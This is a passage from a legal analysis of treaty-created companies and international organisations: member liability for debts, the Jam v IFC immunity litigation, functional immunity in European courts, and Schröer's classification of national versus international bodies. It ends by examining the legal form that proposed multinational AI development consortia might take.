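Higgins worried that if members were liable for an organisation's debts, they would interfere in almost every decision and end its independence. Her argument is weaker for a company whose owners already control it. The Tin Council's members sat on the body that supervised the manager, and they could have stopped the trading.

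The resolution also recommends changes to the law that are more favourable to creditors. An organisation should tell outsiders in advance whether its members will pay its debts, and a failure to do so should count in deciding whether the members are liable. Its rules should also provide for paying its debts if it closes. If they do not, its members should normally have to cover the shortfall in proportion to their budget contributions or capital. A member that withdraws less than a year before the organisation closes should pay as if it had stayed. If this had been the law in 1979, and the Arab organisation's rules had not dealt with its remaining debts, the three departing states might have had to share those debts with Egypt.

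But under these recommendations a creditor could be better off if an insolvent organisation closed than if it survived without money, so the members might keep it in existence to avoid paying.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, took a similar position on membership in its articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). Under these articles, a member state is responsible for an organisation's wrongful act if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on it. Other articles cover states that help, direct or coerce an organisation, or use it to evade their own obligations.

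These articles would not have helped the tin brokers much, because they concern breaches of international law, and failing to repay a loan under an English contract is not normally one. The articles' authority is also uncertain. The commission cautioned, in the commentary reproduced in *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilità internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), that they may not yet carry the same weight as its articles on states. The United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2011, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*.

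### How to exclude liability

States can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing a rule into the treaty. Higgins counted about sixteen treaties that limited or excluded the members' liability, most of them for development banks and commodity organisations. They used three main kinds of clause:

- A membership clause provides that no member is "liable by reason of its membership for obligations of the organization". The International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies, has one.
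- A share clause limits liability to "the unpaid portion of the issue price of the shares". The World Bank has this clause, and the Asian Development Bank combines it with a membership clause.
- A borrowing clause excludes liability for the organisation's loans.

The share clause also confirms a duty to pay. Suppose a state subscribes 100 million dollars of capital and pays in 20 million. It can be made to pay no more than the remaining 80 million, but it must pay that sum if the organisation calls for it. Bankers refer to the unpaid part as callable capital. Five such states would back the organisation's debts with 400 million dollars without paying it in advance.

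Creditors in the tin case argued that states would not bother to exclude a liability they did not have. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson replied that cautious states might exclude it anyway because the law was unclear. The sugar and cocoa agreements give the creditors some support. The sugar agreement gained a no-liability clause in 1977 together with a power to borrow, and lost both in 1984. The cocoa agreement also lost its clause when it lost its power to borrow. The drafters evidently thought that borrowing put the members at risk, but they may have included the clauses out of caution rather than a belief that the members would otherwise owe the money.

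After the Tin Council collapsed, the states that renewed the natural rubber agreement in 1987 limited their liability, "whether to the organization or to third parties", to their contributions to the budget and the buffer stock. The mention of third parties ruled out claims like those the tin creditors had made.

To follow the 1995 resolution, states should adopt such a clause before the company does business with outsiders, and make its terms specific. The company should also repeat the clause in its contracts, because a supplier is unlikely to read the treaty. The clause cannot release members from paying capital they have promised. Some treaties, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also protect the host state from claims against the organisation. Such protection would have addressed Lord Templeman's concern that Britain would have to pay for everyone.

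### What lenders can ask for instead

A lender that knows the owners will not pay can ask for other protection before it lends. Lord Templeman had little sympathy for creditors who had not done so. He observed that traders had known since 1897 that they dealt with a company at their own risk unless they obtained security or guarantees from its members.

The wording of a guarantee determines who can use it. Under the tin treaty, members that gave guarantees were liable to the Council, up to a fixed amount. A bank could benefit only if the Council collected the money, as with the state guarantees at Eurofima. A lender is much safer if each state signs a contract directly with it. In Britain, the lender could then rely on that contract instead of the unenforceable treaty, and the state probably could not claim immunity, because a 1978 act removes it for commercial transactions.

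Callable capital is weaker than a direct guarantee because the organisation normally has to make the call. A lender should therefore check who can make it, whether the owners' representatives could refuse to, and whether the members have promised a fixed sum or a share of all expenses. Members of the United Nations must bear its expenses in the shares set by the General Assembly, so the organisation can ask them for money to pay outsiders. Higgins found no general duty of this kind for organisations whose members had promised only fixed contributions.

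Tangible security helps only if it keeps its value when the borrower fails, and tin lost its value when the Tin Council failed. Higgins also recommended insurance. Large banks can negotiate for such protections, but a small supplier or an accident victim usually cannot. A treaty that excludes the owners' liability should therefore also require the company to hold insurance or reserves for claims from such creditors.

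## The International Finance Corporation in the US Supreme Court: immunity for commercial activity

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that finances private business. States created it by treaty and own its shares, and it is based in Washington. It provided about 23 billion dollars in financing in 2018 and had 185 member countries by 2021. The Tin Council's creditors lost their money because the Council had none left. The IFC has ample funds, but Indian villagers who blamed it for pollution could not get a court to decide whether it owed them anything.

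In the late 2000s the IFC lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, an Indian company, for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the dispute. The loan required the company to follow plans to protect local people and their environment. The IFC's own ombudsman found that the company had not followed them, and that the IFC had neither supervised the project adequately nor withdrawn its money.

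In 2015 Budha Ismail Jam and other local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington. They alleged that the plant had polluted their land, air and water, and claimed damages for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. They could not sue the IFC in India, because it is immune there.

### Two readings of "same immunity"

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives international organisations "the same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. It covers only organisations that the United States participates in and the president has designated. The president can limit or withdraw the immunity, and an organisation can expressly waive it.

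In 1945 foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts. The State Department usually asked judges to grant it, and they usually agreed. In 1952 the department adopted the restrictive theory, under which a foreign state is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this theory into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. Under that act, whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. Buying boots for an army is therefore commercial, and the seller can sue a foreign government that does not pay.

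The IFC argued that the 1945 statute had fixed organisations' immunity at its level that year, while the villagers argued that this immunity changed with the immunity of states. The federal appeals court in Washington had adopted the fixed reading in 1998, in a case about the Inter-American Development Bank. The lower courts followed that reading and dismissed the villagers' suit.

The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 17-1011*, records that the Court reversed the lower courts by seven votes to one on 27 February 2019. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that "same" most naturally means continuing equality. He also relied on the rule that a statute referring to a general body of law adopts that law as it stands whenever the question arises. Schröer had faced a similar problem with the French law that applies to Basel-Mulhouse Airport, and had preferred to apply that law as it stood at the date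 of the treaty.

The history of the 1945 statute also supports the Court. The House of Representatives passed a version that expressly granted absolute immunity, and the Senate replaced that grant with the words about foreign governments.

Justice Breyer dissented. He thought the statute's wording left the question open, so he looked to its purpose. Howe (2019), in *Justices hold that international organizations do not have near-complete immunity*, quotes his view that many Americans after the Second World War saw such organisations as a way to reduce the risk of conflict and promote prosperity. Congress had wanted to attract them to the United States, and complete immunity served that aim.

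Breyer also warned that some organisations' core work is arguably commercial. This objection is serious because a state that loses immunity for its purchases still has it for making laws or running an army, whereas a development bank mainly lends money and so could lose immunity for most of its work.

The majority called the IFC's fears of a flood of lawsuits "inflated". It said that an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity than the statute, that some lending by development banks may not count as commercial, and that a claim needs a sufficient link to the United States. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, doubted that charters would help much, because members may be unwilling to amend them and American courts apply some treaties only after a further act of Congress. Perkins and Pei worked for the law firm that had defended the bank in the 1998 case,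 but a later ruling on the World Health Organization's charter supported their point.

### Why the villagers still lost

The Supreme Court decided only which rule applied. Under the relevant part of the commercial exception, a suit must be "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere. Courts therefore look for the core of the suit, or its gravamen.

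The leading example is a 2015 Supreme Court case about an American woman who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured while boarding an Austrian state railway train. The Court held that the core of her suit was in Austria, because there was nothing wrong with selling her the pass.

The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, applied this test in its second ruling on the villagers' suit, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2020), and again found the IFC immune. The appeals court agreed in July 2021. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, its judges Rogers and Randolph (2021) explained that the plant had injured the villagers in India, and that without the plant nothing would have been wrong with the IFC's payments.

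The villagers argued that the court should consider only the IFC's own conduct. The IFC had approved the loan, paid out the money and supervised the project from Washington, while another company ran the plant. The judges replied that a court must first establish what the whole case is based upon, and that nothing in the statute stops it from considering other people's conduct when it does so.

The comparison with the rail pass is imperfect because selling the pass was harmless in itself, whereas the villagers alleged that the IFC had kept paying a borrower that was breaking the conditions of its loan. If that was negligent, some of the negligence took place in Washington. The Supreme Court declined the villagers' request to hear the case again.

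The ruling leaves a lender based in Washington largely safe from claims over damage that its borrowers cause abroad. *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court*, an EJIL: Talk! comment on the 2020 decision, predicted that hardly any of the feared cases would follow.

Without immunity, the IFC could still have asked the court to dismiss the case so that it could be heard in a more convenient country. The note *Jam v. International Finance Corp* considers the suit a good candidate for this, since most of the events took place in India. Such a dismissal might have served the villagers better, because American judges can require a defendant to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's courts before dismissing a case. The IFC might then have had to give up its immunity in India.

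### American cases since 2021

Another suit against the IFC ended in a settlement, which a court approved in 2024. The suit concerned Corporación Dinant, a palm oil company in Honduras. The IFC had approved a 30 million dollar loan to the company in 2009, according to Devex's *Honduran farmers, IFC settle suit alleging violence linked to investment*. Farming families alleged that the company's armed agents had attacked them to take their land, and that the IFC shared the blame. EarthRights International (2024), which represented the families, said this was the first time an international financial institution had provided a remedy to end a suit by an injured community. The settlement created no legal rule, but the IFC would have had less reason to negotiate if it had still had almost complete immunity.

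A group of Cuban doctors has got further in court than the Indian villagers. They sued the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) over a programme that sent Cuban doctors to Brazil. They describe the programme as forced labour. According to their complaint, Brazil paid PAHO through a bank account in Washington. PAHO passed 85 per cent of the money to Cuba and 10 per cent to the doctors, and kept 5 per cent. PAHO maintains it was running a public health programme.

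American law makes it a separate offence to profit knowingly from forced labour. In *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*, Henderson (2022) therefore distinguished the case from the villagers'. An ordinary loan becomes wrongful only because of what happens elsewhere, but the wrong alleged against PAHO was the financial transaction itself, which took place in Washington. The court let that claim continue. The trial court had held PAHO immune from the claims that it had trafficked the doctors itself, and the appeal did not cover those claims.

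PAHO also relied on the World Health Organization's constitution, which provides for the immunities "necessary for the fulfillment of its objective". The court assumed that PAHO could benefit from this provision, but found it far too general for judges to apply. The constitution left the details to a separate agreement, which the United States had never ratified.

The doctors' case also shows how long a dispute about immunity can take. After two years of failed negotiations over evidence, the trial judge ordered PAHO to answer two written questions, send one witness and comply with ten requests for documents. PAHO appealed, but on 14 August 2026 the appeals court ruled that it could not yet appeal the order, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). Nearly eight years after the case began,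 no court had finally decided whether PAHO was immune.

An organisation with a sufficiently clear treaty can avoid most of this. A convention ratified by the United States protects the United Nations from "every form of legal process". In 2025 a federal judge in New York relied on it to dismiss a suit against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, over the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Trump administration had argued that UNRWA was not covered, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) adds that the judge did not need to consider the 1945 statute. The plaintiffs appealed, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026, according to a brief published by Holtzman Vogel (2026).

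### Functional immunity in Europe

European countries usually set out an organisation's immunity in its founding treaty or headquarters agreement. These texts are based on functional immunity, the principle that an organisation should have as much immunity as it needs to do its work. International law experts who supported the IFC in the Supreme Court argued that the line between sovereign and commercial acts is "meaningless" for such bodies. An organisation has no territory to govern, and everything it does serves the tasks its members gave it.

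The two approaches can lead to different results for a supplier who sells furniture to an organisation and is not paid. Under the American rule the purchase is commercial, so the supplier can probably sue if the deal took place in the United States. Under functional immunity the organisation can argue that it needs an office to do its work, and a court that accepts this will dismiss the claim.

Functional immunity therefore has a weakness as a legal test. Almost anything an organisation does can count as necessary to its functions, and a judge who disagrees has to decide how the organisation should work. Reinisch (2000), in *International Organizations Before National Courts*, observed that most cases arise from routine disputes about jobs and contracts. He looked for a rule that would exempt certain kinds of dispute from national courts instead of protecting the organisation itself.

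The European Court of Human Rights considered the problem from the claimant's perspective in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt while employed by outside firms. When the work ended, they claimed that German law on temporary labour had made them the agency's employees. The German courts held that the agency was immune.

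The programmers could not bring the agency before the human rights court, because it was not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. They complained instead that Germany had denied them access to a court. The judges accepted that immunity served a legitimate purpose, since it protected organisations from interference by individual governments. But the restriction on access to a court had to be proportionate, and an important factor was whether the claimants had another reasonable way to protect their rights. The programmers lost because they could go to the agency's appeals board and also claim against the firms that had hired them.

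Some national courts made this factor a condition of immunity. In 2005 France's highest civil court allowed a dismissed employee to sue the African Development Bank, because the bank had no staff tribunal when the dispute arose. In 2009 Belgium's highest court refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a dispute with a former employee, Siedler. The organisation had an appeals commission, but its governing council appointed the members for short terms and hearings were not public.

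The human rights court itself has been more cautious. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. the Netherlands* (2013), relatives of men killed in the 1995 massacre had sued the United Nations for failing to protect them. The judges held that the lack of any other way to bring a claim against the organisation did not by itself make its immunity unlawful. The claim concerned a military operation under the Security Council, so the judgment does not necessarily extend to a body that sells goods or lends money. But in 2010 the Swiss court that protected Argentina's deposits at the Bank for International Settlements had already accepted that commercial creditors could be left without an independent tribunal.

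### Who should hear the claim

The main reason for immunity is that no single member's courts should control a body that belongs to all the members. If an American judge could award damages for the way the IFC supervises loans in India, American law would influence its lending everywhere, and the other members would bear part of the cost. Courts in different countries might also give it conflicting orders. Several governments supported the IFC in the Supreme Court through a brief by Member Countries and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (2018).

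Protecting the members' equality is a good reason to keep a dispute away from one member's judges, but it does not justify leaving the dispute without any judge. The members could create a neutral tribunal that would do this just as well.

The ombudsman had confirmed much of what the villagers said about the loan but could not make the IFC pay, and they could not sue the IFC in India or the United States. They could presumably still sue the power company in India, but that suit would not test whether the IFC had done its own job. The Center for Global Development concluded that the IFC's complaints system had failed, and that victims need some recourse when an organisation ignores its own safeguards. The risk of a lawsuit also gives an organisation a reason to improve its internal procedures.

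Breyer replied that organisations had already found a balance by waiving immunity for some claims and agreeing to other ways of settling disputes. These waivers have mainly helped those who do business with an organisation. The IFC's founding treaty allows lawsuits against it, but the appeals court in Washington had held in 2017 that this did not cover the villagers' suit. For development banks, the court generally considers whether a waiver would "enhance the marketability" of the bank's financial products, according to Justia's *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022). A waiver for bondholders easily meets this test, because investors are unlikely to buy bonds from a borrower they cannot sue, but a waiver for people who live near a power station does not. States could avoid this result by listing the claims they mean to allow, including those for personal injury and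 property damage.

Someone who has no contract with an organisation can go to arbitration only if the organisation offers it, either in its founding texts or after the dispute has begun. The European Patent Organisation offered arbitration to Klausecker, a disabled man it had refused to employ. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights held that this offer was a reasonable alternative to the German courts.

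The Inter-American Development Bank has a procedure for punishing fraud and corruption in the projects it finances. An investigator, a sanctions officer and a committee examine the evidence in turn. The bank used this procedure to bar two executives and a company from its projects. They sued, alleging that it had withheld documents and prejudged the case. In *Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank*, Henderson (2022) held that the bank was immune because the core of their suit was its disciplinary process, not a commercial contract.

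The internal appeal had some effect, since the committee had reduced one executive's ban from ten years to eight. But the bank's rules provide that they "do not themselves confer any rights" on anyone. A European court applying *Waite and Kennedy* would have had to consider whether such a procedure was a reasonable substitute for a judge. The American court did not have to, because neither the 1945 statute nor the commercial exception makes immunity depend on whether another remedy exists.

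## What decides whose law governs a treaty company

States have given their joint companies very different mixtures of national law, treaty rules and privileges.

| | Personality | Governing law | Immunity | Tax | Who pays its debts | Who can amend the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank for International Settlements | Swiss and international | Founding texts, then international law; Swiss law for formalities | From most lawsuits; no seizure of deposits without its consent | No direct taxes, except on some real estate | The Bank, which can call for unpaid share capital | Central banks; for twelve articles, also Switzerland with the other founding governments |
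| Eurofima | Swiss | Convention, statutes, then Swiss law | None in the founding texts | Six Swiss concessions | The company; states guarantee what railways owe it | General meeting, with government vetoes on listed subjects |
| Moselle company | German | Treaty, statutes, then German law | None | No tax on profits | The company; no state had to cover a shortfall | All three states |
| Eurochemic | Belgian, with some international rights | Convention, statutes, then Belgian law | No seizure of the plant or its materials | No direct taxes, at first for five years | The company; governments paid extra to save it | General assembly and the governments |
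| Basel-Mulhouse Airport | International | Convention, statutes, then French law | Disputed | French corporation tax, which the two states share | The airport; the states' liability is unsettled | Both governments, on a proposal from the board |
| Urenco | English | English law | None | Ordinary taxes | The company | Shareholders, with the consent of all three governments |

Schröer traced most differences of this kind to whether the founders use a national type of company, such as a Belgian share company or a German GmbH, or create a new legal person under international law. In his view, a company of a national type is legally a national company modified by a treaty, not an international one, even if governments own all of it.

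A national body does not have to be a commercial company. In 1951 the German state of Baden and the port authority of Strasbourg agreed to set up a joint administration for the port of Kehl, across the Rhine. They made it a public-law corporation of Baden, so Schröer put it in the same group as Eurofima.

### What follows from the choice

| Question | National company | International body |
|---|---|---|
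| When does the host state's company and contract law apply? | Always, unless the founding texts expressly exclude a rule | When the treaty borrows it and the founding texts leave a subject open |
| How should a court read the treaty? | Narrowly | Broadly |
| Can the body's purpose set aside a rule of that law? | No | Yes |
| Does the body have powers that its texts do not mention? | No | Yes, if its purpose requires them |
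| Can it make legal rules of its own? | A private company cannot | Yes, for example on staff |

Suppose Swiss and French law both required companies to hold a yearly meeting with their lenders, and neither Eurofima's texts nor the airport's mentioned one. Eurofima would have to hold the meeting, because every Swiss rule applies to it unless its own texts exclude that rule. The airport would not, because French law can be used to settle questions that arise as the airport operates, but not to require additional events such as this meeting.

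Schröer reasoned that a national company type comes with a complete set of rules. Anyone who deals with a GmbH can look up what it may do and who can sign for it, and a court that read exemptions into the treaty would make those rules unreliable. International law has no ready-made type except the state, so the founders of an airport have to write their own rules, and lawyers have to work out the rest from the airport's purpose.

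Schröer also held that legal principles common to the member states fill gaps in an international body's rules before the host state's law does, and that they do not apply to national companies. But he admitted that this distinction would make no practical difference, since the host state's law contains those principles anyway.

His division also leaves out many of the rules that matter most to a business. Tax, safety and building rules bind both groups unless the host state has agreed to an exemption. The airport was liable for French corporation tax despite its international personality.

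### Implied powers

An implied power is one that a body has because it needs it to do its work, even though its treaty does not mention it. The leading authority is a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which held that the United Nations could claim compensation when someone injured its staff on duty. The Court reasoned that the organisation's rights followed from its aims and tasks, as stated or implied in its founding texts and developed in practice.

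Schröer accepted such powers for international bodies but not for national companies. If German law barred a GmbH from insuring ships, the Moselle company could not have justified selling such insurance by arguing that the waterway needed it. The three governments would have had to write the permission into the treaty.

The lawyer Finn Seyersted went further than Schröer. He thought international bodies could do anything their founding texts did not exclude, much as states can, and needed express authority only to bind states or individuals. This would be simpler for outsiders, because on Schröer's view a bank that lends to the airport has to consider whether the loan serves the airport's purpose. Schröer conceded that his approach left the law uncertain, and compared it to national law before fixed company types developed.

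A company such as Eurochemic, which had both kinds of personality, falls on both sides of the division, so a lawyer has to classify each legal question as well as the company. Schröer derived Eurochemic's national powers from Belgian company law and its international powers from its purpose. On this reading, Belgian law decided whether Eurochemic could issue bonds, while the extent of its right to move fuel through Denmark depended on what reprocessing required.

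### Drück's objection

Drück thought the treaty's purpose limits the host state's law for national companies too. According to Schröer, he reasoned that Belgian law applied to Eurochemic through the convention's subsidiary-law clause, and that a rule that applies because of a treaty has to serve the treaty's purpose. A Belgian rule that obstructed reprocessing would therefore not apply.

Schröer replied that Belgian law applied because Eurochemic was a Belgian company, and that the clause merely confirmed this. Schröer argued that a treaty's purpose did not limit national law in companies whose treaties had no such clause, so adding one could not change that. It would be odd if a clause that calls for Belgian law weakened it. But Schröer assumed part of what had to be proved, since Drück could have argued that a treaty's purpose limits national law with or without a clause.

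The treaties are better evidence for Schröer. The governments that signed the Eurofima treaty listed the company's tax concessions one by one, and those that signed the Moselle treaty excluded particular German rules on dissolving a GmbH. They would hardly have needed to if the treaty's purpose had been enough to displace ordinary law, though they may have wanted to be safe. The preamble of the *Convention relative à la constitution d'«Eurofima»* also calls the help Eurofima needs "exceptional measures", which suggests that ordinary law is the rule.

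The later convention for the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, a physics laboratory in Germany, is even clearer. It assigns the laboratory's construction and operation to a limited-liability company. The text in the Suomen säädöskokoelma, Finland's official collection of laws and treaties, subjects the company to German law "unless otherwise provided under this Convention". A judge would find it hard to treat the laboratory's general purpose as one of these exceptions.

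Schröer did give weight to the treaty's purpose in relations between the governments. If Belgium had banned share companies from storing plutonium, a Belgian court would have had to apply the ban to Eurochemic. But the other governments could have argued that Belgium was defeating the purpose of a treaty it had signed and owed the company an exemption. He thought good faith obliged a host state to leave the agreed statutes alone, even if the treaty contained no such promise.

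This is a better solution than Drück's because a supplier or an accident victim can rely on Belgian law as published, while the governments argue about the treaty's purpose among themselves. The company is worse off, because it has to obey the rule until the governments agree.

### The Bank as a counterexample

The Bank for International Settlements is the hardest case for Schröer. In 1965 he thought that Swiss company law applied to it, because its founders had created a Swiss share company. The Swiss government's 1930 explanation to parliament supports him, since it described the charter as an act of domestic Swiss law that gave the Bank Swiss legal personality.

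In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements Arbitration Partial Award*, the tribunal quoted this explanation but reached the opposite conclusion. Schröer had relied on the legal form the founders chose. The tribunal gave more weight to the treaty behind that form, to the Bank's public tasks and to its recognition by other states. It then interpreted the statutes as Schröer would have interpreted those of an international body, citing the 1949 opinion on implied purposes and using the Bank's past practice as evidence that the statutes allowed new articles.

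The tribunal's account of the Bank's founding in 1930 also weakens Schröer's premise that the legal form shows which law the founders wanted. In that account, the governments needed Switzerland to create the Bank but did not want Swiss law to govern it.

A theory based only on the founders' choice also cannot easily account for later recognition, which can change a company's status. Switzerland expressly recognised the Bank's international personality in 1987, more than twenty years after Schröer wrote.

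*The Unique Legal Status of the Bank for International Settlements* (2004) treats the Bank's position as settled by the award. This seems right at least for disputes with shareholders, because they go to the tribunal that made the award and not to a Swiss judge, who might have started from the Swiss charter. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Arbitral Tribunal*, the tribunal still has five members with five-year terms, and the 1930 agreement requires its chair to be an American citizen.

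The classification affected the tribunal's reasoning more than the result. Even if the Bank had been a Swiss company, its charter would have placed the amended statutes above Swiss law, so the recall of the private shares would probably still have been valid. The tribunal also borrowed the 5 per cent interest rate from the Swiss code, which Schröer could have applied directly.

The charter's wording explains the Bank's position better than either label does. It gave the statutes precedence over Swiss law and, unlike Eurofima's convention, did not provide for Swiss law to fill gaps in them.

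### Eurofima's two dates

Eurofima could also look international under the tribunal's tests. It is based on a treaty and, according to the convention's preamble, serves a public interest and has an "international character". It calls itself a "supranational organisation" and has described itself as a "public international body" in its bond documents.

These descriptions are weak evidence of which company law applies. Investors often call any borrower that several states own or support "supranational", and a body can be public and international under prospectus rules while Swiss law governs its general meeting. The convention's reference to Swiss law is much more specific.

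The 2026 changes to the statutes are a better test, because Switzerland and the company dated them differently. In *Modifications des Statuts* (2026), the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs informed the governments that changes to twelve articles applied from 21 February, the day after the deadline for objections. The company treated them as effective from 5 March, when the Basel commercial register confirmed the entry.

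Suppose the general meeting had voted on 1 March, with a majority that was sufficient under the new statutes but not under the old ones. The decision would be valid if the new statutes took effect on Switzerland's date, but not if they took effect on the company's date.

Schröer's rules favour the later date. If a court reads the convention narrowly, its three-month period settles only when governments can no longer object. It does not expressly release Eurofima from registering the change, which Swiss company law probably requires. But Article 2 supports the earlier date, because it makes amendments effective despite any contrary Swiss rule, and a rule that delays them is arguably contrary. Eurofima waited for the change to be registered, as a Swiss company would.

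As the two dates show, Schröer's division is most useful when the founding texts are silent or ambiguous, because it gives a court a starting point. But it cannot replace clear wording, and one sentence on when amendments take effect would have avoided the problem.

### Who can protect the company abroad

Through diplomatic protection, a state takes up the claim of one of its nationals against another state. A company's nationality therefore decides which government can take up its claim. According to a United Nations report on diplomatic protection, Belgians held an estimated 88 per cent of the shares in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company, when measures by the Spanish authorities ruined it. Belgium sued Spain, but in 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim because the right to bring it belonged to the company's own state.

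Seidl-Hohenveldern saw no difficulty in a state protecting a treaty company of a national type. Switzerland can protect Eurofima, and Belgium could have protected Eurochemic. The host state is usually also a partner, so it has a real interest in the company. But it will not bring a claim against itself, so if Belgium had confiscated Eurochemic's plant, the other governments would have had to rely on their own rights under the convention, which prohibited confiscation.

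An international body has no nationality, and Seidl-Hohenveldern compared it to a stateless person. He considered letting the host state protect it, because the host state's law fills the gaps in its rules. He also considered letting the international organisation that set up the company, if there was one, protect it. He rejected both options because the founders had wanted to free the company from such ties.

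His own solution was to lift the corporate veil, that is, to disregard the company's separate legal personality. Each partner state could then claim for its share of the loss, or all of them could claim together for the whole. If a third country seized the airport's equipment, for example, France and Switzerland could bring a joint claim.

The Barcelona Traction judgment does not rule this out. Belgium lost in a case where Canada could have claimed, whereas the airport has no other state to turn to. The Court also accepted that lifting the corporate veil may be right in some cases. But if the partner states treat the company's losses as their own, they will find it harder to deny responsibility for its debts. Seidl-Hohenveldern could accept this more easily than most governments because he thought the partners were responsible for the company's acts anyway.

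The body might also bring the claim itself, as the Court allowed the United Nations to do in 1949. But the Court relied on the fact that most of the world's states had created the United Nations, and France and Switzerland alone could not oblige a third country to accept the airport as a claimant.

### How far the states can ignore their own rules

Seidl-Hohenveldern regarded the states as masters of the treaty even when the company exists under one member's law. He argued that the states were free to ignore the amendment procedure in the company's statutes, citing a 1966 decision of Germany's Federal Court on private contracts. The contract in that case required amendments to be in writing, but the court held that the partners could change it by all acting differently over a period of time.

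The comparison works best when the treaty states also own the company, as at the Moselle company. But railways own Eurofima, and most of the central banks that belong to the Bank for International Settlements come from countries not party to its 1930 convention. If the parties changed the Bank's voting rules among themselves, these central banks could lose influence without a vote and without their governments having a say. The amendment procedure protects them, so the treaty parties' agreement is a poor reason to ignore it.

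His exception for amendment rules that are mandatory under national law protects Urenco's shareholders well. If the three governments rewrote the company's articles without them, English company law would not recognise the change. The exception may give Eurofima's railways little protection, because their convention already lets the statutes override Swiss law.

States have the most freedom to change a treaty company's statutes when the company is an international body, because no national company law backs its amendment procedure. France and Switzerland could probably change the statutes of Basel-Mulhouse airport without waiting for two thirds of its board to propose the change.

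Even a valid amendment does not necessarily end the claims of people who lose rights by it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal found that the Bank had properly amended its statutes to recall the private shares, but treated the price of those shares as a separate question.

National constitutions may set another limit if a parliament approved the original terms, as the German parliament had approved Saarlor's 25 years.

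## What the legal form would mean for a jointly owned AI developer

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways for governments to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together. Most plans explain who would join, how members would vote and how they would keep the technology secure. Few explain what kind of legal body would own the computers and models, or what would happen if someone sued it.

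### What the proposals leave open

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that states create a consortium by treaty and allow only it to build the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ computing operations. The consortium would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore.

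The paper proposes no rules on legal personality, immunity, tax, debts or amendment, although some of its plans depend on them. For example, scientists would have to sign secrecy agreements and could go to prison for breaking them, but a consortium cannot imprison anyone. A state would have to make the breach a crime and prosecute it, so the facility could not be wholly outside national law.

Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a commercial model. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but it needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners for fourteen kinds of important decision. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to renegotiate them later, and the agreements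 of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies would receive profits but no votes. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes.

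The draft treaty does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough to amend the treaty alone. In Forethought's summary of the plan, amendments also require the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

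Under the draft, the organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop them. It would need legal personality to own anything, but the draft does not mention this or include rules on governing law, immunity, tax or debts. Forethought presents the draft as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization because rules on AI lag behind the technology. Closing that gap is a different task from owning a developer.

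### The European Union's joint undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from early 2025, discusses legal form in more detail. It proposes an institution for trustworthy AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. An adviser to the Centre compared six existing institutional models and recommended a joint undertaking, a body that the European Union (EU) can create under its own treaty for research with public and private partners.

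A joint undertaking can have a flexible governing structure and take money from both governments and companies. It can also develop commercial products and, if its governing board agrees, distribute profits. The EU can set one up quickly. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's public supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. The Centre feared that a separate treaty like CERN's would take years.

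EuroHPC's founding rules settle most of the questions that the other AI proposals leave open. The European Union (2021) gave it legal personality, a seat in Luxembourg and the widest legal capacity that each member state allows. Luxembourg's law applies only where EU law doesn't cover a matter. The EU also extended its own privileges and immunities to EuroHPC and gave the Court of Justice jurisdiction over staff disputes and claims for damage caused by staff. EuroHPC is "solely responsible for meeting its obligations", which appears to rule out claims against its members.

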